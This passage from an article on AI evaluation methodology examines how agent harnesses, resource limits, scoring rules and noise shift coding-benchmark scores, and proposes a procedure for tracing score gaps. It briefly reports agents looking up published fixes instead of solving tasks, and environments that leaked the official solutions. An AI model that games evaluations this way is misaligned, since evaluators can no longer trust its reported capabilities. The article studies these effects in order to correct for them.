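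Zhang and colleagues use the SWE-bench Pro scores to argue that the harness can matter more than the choice among models of similar strength. In the standardised SEAL harness, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another, about half the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. This doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model in general, because the leading models on any benchmark score close together once weaker models are left out.

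The Terminal-Bench gap is the difference between the best and worst of nine results. Even if all nine harnesses were equally good, a standard error of 2.5 points per result would produce a gap of about 7 points on average. The actual gap is three times as wide, so most of it is probably not due to chance. However, different companies submitted these results, and Gorinova and colleagues point out that users can often set how much computation a model spends on an answer, which can change the score under the same model name.

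The SWE Atlas gaps are much smaller. Scale Labs ranks all scores from 31.2 to 40.8 as tied for second place, including both GPT-5.4 results.

### Controlled studies that find little

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They gave every harness nearly the same instructions and 15 minutes per task, and ran each task once. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks in the three harnesses, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The 95% interval for the largest gap, 8 points, is 0 to 18 points, and the intervals for the smaller gaps include zero.

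The harnesses differed far more in their use of tokens, the word fragments that providers count to measure and bill a model's input and output. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But Goose's count looks too low. With Qwen, it averages about 750 tokens per turn, although harnesses normally resend their instructions and the record of earlier steps every turn. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it uses the totals that the harnesses report, but if Goose's total leaves out resent text, the true ratio could be much smaller.

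Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested much longer tasks. Agents had 2 to 12 hours for each of 36 research problems, such as speeding up a program or improving a small model, and received a score from 0 to 1. The team ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code three times each in Claude Code, OpenCode and the model developer's own harness. Opus had only two different harnesses because its developer's harness is Claude Code.

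Each model's average best-of-three score changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. The average over all runs changed by up to 0.055, for Kimi, because Kimi was less consistent in Claude Code. The three models kept the same order in every setting, but this was a weak test of the ranking because Opus led GPT-5.5 by 0.076 in Claude Code, which is larger than any score change between harnesses.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) compares harnesses and models directly. GPT-5.5 solved between 19.1% and 24.0% of the tasks depending on which of five harnesses it used, a spread of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.7 had a spread of 7.2 points across three harnesses. Twelve models in a single harness had a spread of 16.8 points, roughly three times as much. Some of this difference arises because larger samples tend to have wider ranges, and the paper tested more models than harnesses. If scores roughly follow a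 bell curve, the standard deviation is about 5 points between models and 2 to 4 between harnesses, so models still matter more, but by less than a factor of three.

A weak harness would make a model look less capable than it is, so organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have reason to ask whether commercial harnesses do better. METR, one such organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two products with METR's own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop, while Triframe generates several possible actions and picks the highest rated.

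When METR repeatedly resampled its data at random, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie. GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own harness, was if anything better. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus in Claude Code barely changed the result. METR suggests that the commercial products showed no advantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

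Improving a harness by giving models better access to tools consistently raised their results on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. This finding did not come from a comparison with commercial harnesses. AISI also found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The token budget can therefore matter as much as the harness, so a comparison has to separate their effects.

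### The rerun baseline

Most of these studies do not show how much a score changes when a model is rerun in the same harness with nothing changed. Liu and Han (2026) measured this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and compared it with the effect of changing the harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran every model in at least one of them.

All seven models worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han dropped eight tasks that need the internet and divided the rest into the 45 hardest and 447 others. They also cut off web access, because in earlier runs agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published repair in 71% of attempts. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved, with one number per run:

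| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

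No harness consistently scores highest. Averaged over the seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses is 1.5 points, which is not significant. A single run can be misleading. In its first run, HY4-Preview solved five more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, an apparent gap of 11 points, but in its second run it solved 24 tasks in every harness.

Liu and Han also counted flips, tasks that the model solved in one run but not in the other. At the median, rerunning flipped 13% of the hard tasks, and so did changing the harness. Changing the model flipped 26%. Scores move less than this because flips in opposite directions cancel. If six of 45 tasks flip at random, the total typically changes by √6 ≈ 2.4 tasks, or about 5 points.

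A harness might still be reliably better at certain tasks. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models and found 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved the task in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 cases, and a different one succeeded each time in 7, about the split expected by chance.

With only 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, so these results cannot rule out sizeable effects for a single model. A test on the larger set would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Liu and Han ran four of the models on that set, giving twelve pairwise comparisons between harnesses. In eight of them, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions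 and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

Even the larger set produced a false alarm. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that chance would produce about once in 40 tries. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

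Two harness effects were larger. On the bigger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Liu and Han ran each harness only once on this set, but the gap is well above the smallest difference the set can detect, and they found that OpenCode cut some answers short, which is a likely cause. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, averaged over two runs. This is the largest of 21 differences on the hard tasks, so luck may have inflated it, and the same gap was under 2 points on the bigger set. Model and harness therefore interacted, since OpenCode was the worst harness for Qwen and the best for DeepSeek.

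Costs usually differed more between harnesses than scores did. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode and did not solve detectably more tasks. But Claude Opus 5.5 cost less than 10% more in the most expensive harness than in the cheapest.

Several of the gaps reported earlier could be run-to-run variation. Liu and Han cite a study by Bjarnason and colleagues in which ten runs of an unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. The Chinese company Zhipu AI advertises that its harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with the same model, which is well within that range. The gaps on Terminal-Bench Pro and in *Agents' Last Exam* may also be noise, because they come mostly from single runs. Epoch AI's gaps of 11 and 15 points and HAL's gaps of 34 to 48 points are too large to be noise.

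In two controlled studies, changing the harness moved scores by more than 20 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) pairs every harness with every model, and Liu and Han report that scores for its six harnesses spanned 23.8 points. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a benchmark on which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Rerun noise cannot explain gaps this large, but a poor connection between a harness and the benchmark might. On Claw-SWE-Bench, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

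### Large effects in repeated runs

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models in OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents, with the same tasks, tool permissions and budgets. They ran every task four times and still found that changing the harness had large effects. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst harness on four benchmarks. SWE-bench-45 has 45 software repairs, VitaBench simulates customer services, and LOCA-Bench requires planning with very long inputs.

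| Model | SWE-bench-45 | Terminal-Bench 2 | VitaBench | LOCA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 5.0 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.2 | 18.0 | 5.9 | 74.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 38.3 | 13.2 | 4.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11.7 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 27.7 |

On SWE-bench-45, MiniMax M3 scored 30.6% in Codex CLI and 62.8% in OpenCode. Each score averages 180 attempts. Even if every attempt had a 50% chance of success, which maximizes the variance, the standard error of the gap would be only 5.3 points, so the 32.2-point gap is about 6 standard errors. The ranking of models also changed, with DeepSeek 5.6 points ahead of MiniMax in Codex CLI and 30.6 points behind it in OpenCode.

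These results don't contradict those of Liu and Han, because OpenCode is the only harness the two studies share. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 22% of the tasks with OpenCode in one study and 24% in the other, although the two sets of 45 tasks may not be the same. The largest gaps on SWE-bench-45 arise because MiniMax and Kimi did badly in Codex CLI and DeepAgents, and Liu and Han tested neither these models nor these harnesses.

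### What could reconcile the findings

The harness seems to matter more when inputs are long. All four models in *When Agents Fail* had their widest or second-widest gap on LOCA-Bench, and all four did best there in Codex CLI. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on such tasks the harness determines what is kept. But handling this badly does not always lose many points. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent never shortens the record of earlier steps, and in one run with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of room on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other harnesses solved only 3 of those 11. A long task is also not enough to produce a large effect, since Li and colleagues found small effects on tasks that allowed up to 12 hours.

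A tight token budget can create a gap between harnesses that would otherwise score the same. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 83% of Liu and Han's larger set in all three harnesses. When Liu and Han rescored those results, counting an attempt as failed if the model had produced more than about 7,900 tokens, the scores fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Scores were lower in the harnesses where the model typically wrote more.

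Some gaps come from runs that never produce a result to grade. On AgentSkillOS, another benchmark in *When Agents Fail*, MiniMax M3 averaged only 36 out of 100 in Codex CLI. It averaged about 95 in the attempts that ended normally and produced something to grade, but these were little more than a third of the total. METR found a smaller problem of this kind. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them before comparing the harnesses.

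Epoch AI thinks harnesses affect weaker models most. Liu and Han's tests with Claude Opus 5 fit this view. They removed Claude Code's editing tools, then its command line, and then tried a year-old version, and the model still solved 34 to 37 of the 45 hard tasks. But HAL's 34-point gaps involve Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which were among the strongest models of 2025. And in *When Agents Fail*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored lower than MiniMax and Kimi on most tests but had smaller gaps on three of the four benchmarks.

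A model's score may depend more on how well the model fits the harness than on how strong the model is. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on examples from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the scores of models without this training varied far less.

Developers can also fit a harness to a benchmark. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a harness automatically, using three of their 36 research tasks. The new harness raised the average score of LongCat-2.0, the model it was tuned on, by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. The gain was 0.03 with GPT-5.5, and there was no clear gain on other types of task. Companies that tune a harness on a leaderboard's own tasks can therefore expect a larger gain on the leaderboard than their users will get on other tasks.

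## How the cause of a harness difference is traced

A gap between two harnesses is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't identify one. Gorinova and colleagues similarly complain that coding benchmarks give a single score for a whole system, which can reveal a failure without showing which part to repair. Physicists found the errors in the older bottle experiments by examining one feature of the apparatus at a time. Evaluators have traced several harness differences in much the same way, but more easily, because they can change one setting and rerun the software.

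### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

In 2026 Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were also failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the company looked for the cause.

The benchmark specifies how much memory and processor capacity each task should get. Container software has one setting for the amount it reserves for a container and another for the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

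To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. It kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points in total. But errors and successes did not change together:

- Between one and three times the specified resources, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the success rate varied by less than 2 points, which is within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
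- Between three times the specified resources and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if the model had solved every task that no longer crashed, this would explain only 1.6 points. The other 2 points or more must come from tasks that it had failed without an infrastructure error.

Extra resources mainly removed crashes, up to about three times the specified amount. Above that, they made the test easier, because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit therefore partly determines which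 models do well.

Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models. It also tested 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, and increasing only the memory, to five times the amount, raised the score by 1.54 points. This supports memory as a cause, since the Terminal-Bench tests had varied memory and processor capacity together. However, Anthropic does not report how closely its scores matched the leaderboard after it relaxed the limits, which would have been the most direct test of its explanation.

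### What a flat stretch can hide

Evaluators can vary the memory limit much as physicists vary the wall area in a bottle, but they can't extrapolate to no limit the way physicists extrapolate to zero wall area, because removing the limit also changes the test. Anthropic therefore recommends reserving the specified amount of memory and setting the kill limit higher, with the two chosen so that scores at both levels agree within the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specified amount met this condition. The Terminal-Bench team later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 of the benchmark, and gave every task a time limit of eight hours.

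Agreement across such a range shows that the score is not very sensitive to memory there, but the score could still contain an error. A p-value of 0.40 is compatible with a small real effect, and a steady error can also produce a flat stretch, like the false plateau in MAMBO I.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had many errors that did not depend on memory. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) later repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Nine of these relied on internet downloads that had changed since the team built the benchmark. Eight allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Most of the others had instructions that did not match their tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect. After the repairs, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1 points, twice the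 full effect of removing the resource limits in Anthropic's study.

### Three versions of MMLU

An older case shows how much the scoring rule can matter even without tools or containers. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with four options each. In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that all claimed to run MMLU: the original code from the benchmark's creators, the version in Stanford's HELM, and the one from the research group EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

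| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring rules differed more:

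- The original code compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its answer. The model can get the point even if it would actually have written some other word.
- HELM gives the point only if the model's most probable next word is the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including the text after each letter.

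The effect depended on the model, so subtracting a constant could not have corrected the leaderboard. EleutherAI's version lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points but raised GPT-NeoX's by 7. It also put Falcon ahead of LLaMA 65B, which led by almost 8 points in the original version.

Hugging Face found these differences by reading the three programs side by side. It did not test the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so its account doesn't show how many of the 15 points each caused. Volunteers then rewrote EleutherAI's version to resemble the original, and the scores matched. This confirmed that the cause was somewhere in the code they had changed, but not that the original rule was right. Hugging Face suspects that limiting the answer to one of four letters helps weak models too much.

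To address such problems, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standard prompts and published every raw prompt and answer so that others could look for the cause of a difference.

### A bad connection to the benchmark

The largest gap with a known cause comes from the way an agent handed in its work. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 software repairs with the model GLM 5.1. With a minimal adapter, it solved 19.3% of the tasks, and with a full one 71.2%, averaged over three runs each. (The figures of 19.1% and 73.4% that Liu and Han cite probably come from an earlier version of the paper.)

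With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text that lists the changed lines with their line numbers and the lines around them. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a patch unusable, and the evaluation software could not apply 69.1% of the model's patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's own software generated the patch. The share of unusable patches fell below 1.5%.

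These figures also show roughly how much of the gap comes from unusable patches. With the minimal adapter, about 108 of the 350 patches could be applied, and about 68 of those (63%) solved the task. With the full adapter, about 72% of the patches that could be applied solved the task. If every patch had been usable, the minimal adapter might therefore have scored about 63% instead of 19%, and the format would explain about 43 of the 52 points. This is only an estimate, because the usable patches may have come from easier tasks.

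Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses using the full adapter, which fixed the connection, and still found gaps of 10 points with two models and 24 points with a third.

Zheng and colleagues also inspected the test environments by hand and found an error that raised scores in some of them. The copies of the software projects still contained later versions of the code, including the official fixes, which an agent could look up. Removing the later versions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2, with one run per setting. Comparing harnesses might not have revealed this error, because the harnesses shared it.

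### Effects that appear only under pressure

Some harness differences appear only when the model is short of a resource. Lewis (2026) tested this in *Same Model, Different Harness* with two configurations of one harness. In the control, the model always saw the full record of its earlier steps, and the run stopped when the record no longer fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the other, the harness began shortening older tool results when the window was half full, keeping the beginning and end of each. It also warned the model when it was repeating itself and corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands.

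Lewis ran both configurations with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three window sizes:

| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full record | Solved with shortened results |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The gap disappeared when there was plenty of space, as it should if lack of space causes it. This is better evidence for that cause than the 29 extra tasks at the smallest window would be by themselves. The same changes also helped three other models at that window size.

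But Lewis changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from shortening the record and how much from the warnings or the corrected commands. Lewis plans to test the warnings separately. At the smallest window, the second configuration also made about twice as many model calls, because its runs did not end when the record filled up. Lewis ran each task once per configuration.

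Time limits can have a similar effect. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that switching from Codex to Terminus 2, a harness from the Terminal-Bench team, lowered the accuracy of OpenAI models by up to 29.9 points on the repaired benchmark. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap. They conclude that the slower harness ran out of time rather than making the models less capable. Leaderboards therefore have to enforce time limits. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the Terminal-Bench team asked the developers of one agent, OB-1, to resubmit their scores with the correct limits, and that OB-1 then returned to first place.

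### An error in the records

Sometimes the harnesses work as intended and the fault is in the software that records the results. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared the harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI with deepagents, an open harness that works with models from many providers. The tasks were private, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. On 80 tasks, the success rates differed by only 1.25 points with Claude Opus 4.8, and by the same amount in the other direction with GPT-5.5. The first version, from August 2026, also reported that deepagents was much more expensive, but Arjmandi withdrew the cost ratios in September.

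The error came from counting cached tokens twice. Providers store text that a model has already processed and charge less when a harness sends it again. Anthropic's interface leaves these cached tokens out of its count of input tokens, so the recording software has to add them. The usage records from deepagents already included them, but the software added them anyway. If a run sent 1,000 tokens and 950 of them involved the cache, the software would record 1,950.

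The error was visible in the records, where about 48% of the input came from the cache with deepagents, compared with more than 90% with the other two harnesses. After the correction, the share was about 90% or higher for nearly all model and harness combinations. The cost per solved task was 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with deepagents for Opus, down from 2.6 in the first version, and 1.2 times as high for GPT-5.5, down from 1.8.

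Arjmandi checked the corrected figures against the money that had left the accounts. The OpenAI figures agreed within 4%, but the Anthropic figures were 25 to 29% too low, probably because 58 runs had ended without recording their usage. The true cost ratio between the harnesses for Opus could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness the missing costs came from, so it is still unclear which harness was cheaper.

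The same error had spoiled an attempt to find the cause of the cost difference. Arjmandi had lowered the maximum length of tool outputs in deepagents from 100,000 to 30,000 bytes on 12 tasks. The costs and the 48% share hardly changed, so the first version of the study ruled out long outputs as the cause. But the 48% came from the double counting and would have appeared with any limit. The logs also kept only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so nobody can check whether any output exceeded the new limit. Before evaluators rule out a cause because changing it had no effect, they need to check that the change took place.

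### A plausible cause and a weak confirmation

Liu and Han suspected that cut-off answers caused Qwen3.8-27B's deficit of 8 to 9 points in OpenCode, and their records supported this. In 34 attempts, the model's last response reached OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens, and 33 of those attempts failed. Claude Code also cut off responses, in 52 attempts, but it then prompted the model to continue. Excluding the tasks on which either harness had hit a limit or lost a run to a technical fault reduced OpenCode's deficit by about half.

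Liu and Han then tested possible causes one at a time. OpenCode had a shorter time limit than Claude Code, but none of its attempts on these tasks had reached the limit. Next, they gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make a model continue, and reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off response or without changing any code. OpenCode passed 63% of the attempts with the new prompt, and 59% when they reran the same tasks without it. Most of the apparent recovery was luck, because they had selected tasks that OpenCode had just failed.

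Finally, they raised the limit on response length to about 131,000 tokens. On 73 affected tasks with two attempts each, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). Cut-off responses are still the best explanation for the deficit, but neither repair produced a statistically significant improvement.

### A procedure for tracing a gap

These cases suggest the following steps for two pipelines that give different scores:

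1. **Fix the model's weights and the tasks.** Both pipelines should run the same version of the model on the same version of every task. Otherwise the harness is only one of several possible causes.
2. **Measure the rerun baseline.** If rerunning each pipeline unchanged moves the scores about as much as the gap, there may be nothing to trace.
3. **Run known solutions through both pipelines.** A correct solution should pass and an empty one should fail. Arjmandi required this of every test environment and found one supposedly correct solution that was faulty. Repeating the check also reveals tasks with barely enough memory or time. But a prepared solution usually enters the pipeline after the model's part is finished. A well-formed patch would have passed with OpenClaw's minimal adapter, although the model could rarely write one. A better check uses a script in place of the model, which edits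 files and hands in its work in the way the model has to.
4. **List the tasks that flip.** Only tasks that flip in the same direction in repeated runs are good evidence of a harness effect. Sorting them by type can reveal effects that cancel out. In Arjmandi's study, Opus did 9 points worse in Anthropic's own harness on 61 repair tasks and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest tasks, which together made the difference of 1.25 points. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new data.
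5. **Read the transcripts of those tasks.** Look for the earliest point at which the runs differ in a way that matters, such as a killed process or a missing error message. Successful runs deserve the same attention, because they may contain a copied solution. Where possible, a form of blinding helps: readers should not know which pipeline produced a transcript, though the names of the tools will often give it away.
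6. **Swap components in both directions.** Move one part of X into Y, then the corresponding part of Y into X, and check in the logs that each swap took effect.
7. **Predict the result of a repair and test it on fresh tasks.** Write the prediction down first. Tasks that suggested the explanation are likely to improve by chance alone, as Liu and Han's 41 tasks did.

Scoring rules are the easiest component to swap, because evaluators can apply a new rule to saved results without running the model again. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now distinguish changes to the tasks or their environment, which require new runs, from changes to the scoring, which require only regrading.

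Regrading can reveal a large effect. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and tested whatever code the agent had written by then. With Opus, 32 of the 160 deepagents runs reached this limit, and 11 of those passed. If unfinished runs had counted as failures, deepagents' success rate would have dropped from 50% to 43%, and it would have trailed Anthropic's harness by 5.6 points instead of leading by 1.25.

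### A worked example

Suppose pipeline X scores 70 and pipeline Y scores 60 with the same model and tasks. The transcripts suggest that the test environment and the prompt are responsible. The evaluators move X's environment into Y, then X's prompt, then both:

| | Y's prompt | X's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Y's environment | 60 | 61 |
| X's environment | 66 | 70 |

The environment alone adds 6 points and the prompt alone adds 1. If their effects simply added up, moving both would give 67, but the score is 70. The remaining 3 points belong to the combination:

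70 − 66 − 61 + 60 = 3

Moving both parts closes the whole gap, so the evaluators don't need a third cause to explain it, although two other differences could still be cancelling each other out.

Starting from X gives different figures. If the prompt and the environment are the only differences, X with Y's environment is the same configuration as Y with X's prompt, so it scores 61. The environment therefore accounts for 9 points and, by the same reasoning, the prompt accounts for 4. Someone who swapped parts in only one direction would report either 6 and 1 or 9 and 4, and would not notice that the effect of each part depends on the other. Averaging the two directions gives 7.5 and 2.5, which add up to 10, but this only splits the shared 3 points evenly between the two parts.

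The 3-point combined effect is also the least certain part of the result, because calculating it takes four scores, each with its own noise. Liu and Han cite standard deviations of more than 1.5 points between repeated runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified. If each score in the table comes from one run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the combined effect is √4 × 1.5 = 3 points, as large as the effect. Four runs of each configuration, sixteen in total, would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points and make the effect 2 sigma. The 6-point effect of the environment is easier to establish, since its standard error is 2.1 points with single runs.

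Five components that can each come from X or Y give 32 configurations, so the evaluators first have to use the transcripts to narrow the choice. In this example, the transcripts might show that X's prompt includes an instruction to run a project's complete tests before finishing, and that Y's environment doesn't have enough memory for them. The evaluators could then predict that, with X's prompt in Y's environment, raising only the memory limit will bring the score from 61 to about 70, mostly through gains on tasks where the tests had crashed. If the score stays near 61 on fresh tasks, memory is not the cause, and they need to examine other differences between the two environments.

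## Whether a score has a true value apart from the harness

Finding the cause of a gap between two harnesses doesn't show which score is right. The neutron lifetime has a right answer even while nobody knows it, because a free neutron decays at the same rate with or without walls around it. Physicists who extrapolate to a bottle without walls are trying to estimate that rate. Even if the beam and bottle methods turned out to measure different quantities, both quantities would exist without the apparatus.

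Evaluators have no comparable undisturbed value to aim at. If they take away an agent's prompt, tools and budget, its score drops to zero, because a language model can't open a file or run a test by itself. Zhang and colleagues add that the model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into its context. Evaluators therefore have to choose what a score should equal before they can call it wrong.

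### Three candidates for the true value

Let S(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H, averaged over enough runs to remove the noise. An evaluator could be trying to measure any of these:

1. **The score in one specified harness**, S(M, H₀).
2. **The best score that any harness can draw out**, which is the maximum of S(M, H) over all possible harnesses.
3. **The average score over a stated set of harnesses.**

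The same gap between harnesses can be an error or a real difference, depending on whether we take the score to have a true value apart from the harness. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% of the tasks in the OpenHands harness and 30.2% in the PI harness, a gap of 27 points.

If the quantity being measured is performance in PI, 30.2% is correct apart from noise, and the gap is a real difference between two systems. If it is the best score the model can get in any harness, the PI result is about 27 points too low, and the OpenHands result may be too low as well. If it is the average over the four harnesses, the true value is 40.9%, so the OpenHands result is 16 points too high and the PI result is 11 points too low.

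Knowing why a run failed doesn't settle whether the failure should count toward the score. PI's command line has no default time limit, and on two of the benchmarks in the study, 34 PI runs got stuck on a command that never finished. As with a retry rule, a company choosing a product would want the score to include these failures, while someone who wants to know what the model can do would call them errors.

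Gorinova and colleagues take the first view, arguing that comparing two leaderboard entries means comparing two systems, not two models. Others average across harnesses. For example, *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, ranks five models by their average rank in two shared harnesses.

### When a harness suits one model better than another

The choice would matter less if every harness raised or lowered all models by the same amount. Evaluators could then measure the difference once and correct for it. Interaction prevents this, as in this invented example:

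| | Harness A | Harness B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Model 2 | 64 | 62 | −2 |

On average, B adds 4 points, but the two models' changes differ by 12. Adding 4 to each score from A would predict 64 for model 1 and 68 for model 2 in B. Both predictions are off by 6 points, and they put the wrong model ahead. Model 2 leads by 4 points in A, but model 1 leads by 8 in B. No single correction can therefore fit both models, a problem physicists don't have because all neutrons are alike.

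In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Opus 5 was 7.9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and 30.2 points behind it in PI. The lead in OpenHands is only five tasks in a single run, so it could be luck. The 38-point swing between the harnesses is less likely to be luck. It is about 3.1 sigma if the four scores are independent samples of tasks, though that figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the swing is the largest of several that the study could have reported.

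*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) followed a plan registered in advance to test for an interaction between model and harness. The study ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions for general-purpose assistants, with three attempts each. One harness was a simple loop, and the other two separated planning from acting. The size of the harness effect differed between models by much more than chance would be likely to produce (p < 0.0001). Claude Opus 4.7's score varied most across harnesses, from 56% to 84% on the harder questions.

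That 28-point gap also depends on how interrupted runs are counted. Starace left out runs that ended because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two harnesses, so the gap isn't purely due to planning.

Equal totals can conceal interactions. In *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), a Qwen model solved 100 of 411 software problems in one harness and 101 in another, but nearly equal totals can cover different problems. Liu and Han found that the tasks solved in only one harness change from run to run, so some of these differences are luck. But the study also tested three models in four harnesses under common conditions and found strong statistical evidence of an interaction.

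Not every study finds that the ranking changes. Starace cites work by Ndzomga, covering 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, in which changing the harness made scores harder to predict but left the order of the agents stable. The interaction between model and harness can reverse two models' order only if it is large compared with the gap between their scores, so reversals are more likely between closely matched models.

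### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Any complete grid of models and harnesses can be split into an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the harness and an interaction:

S(M, H) = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

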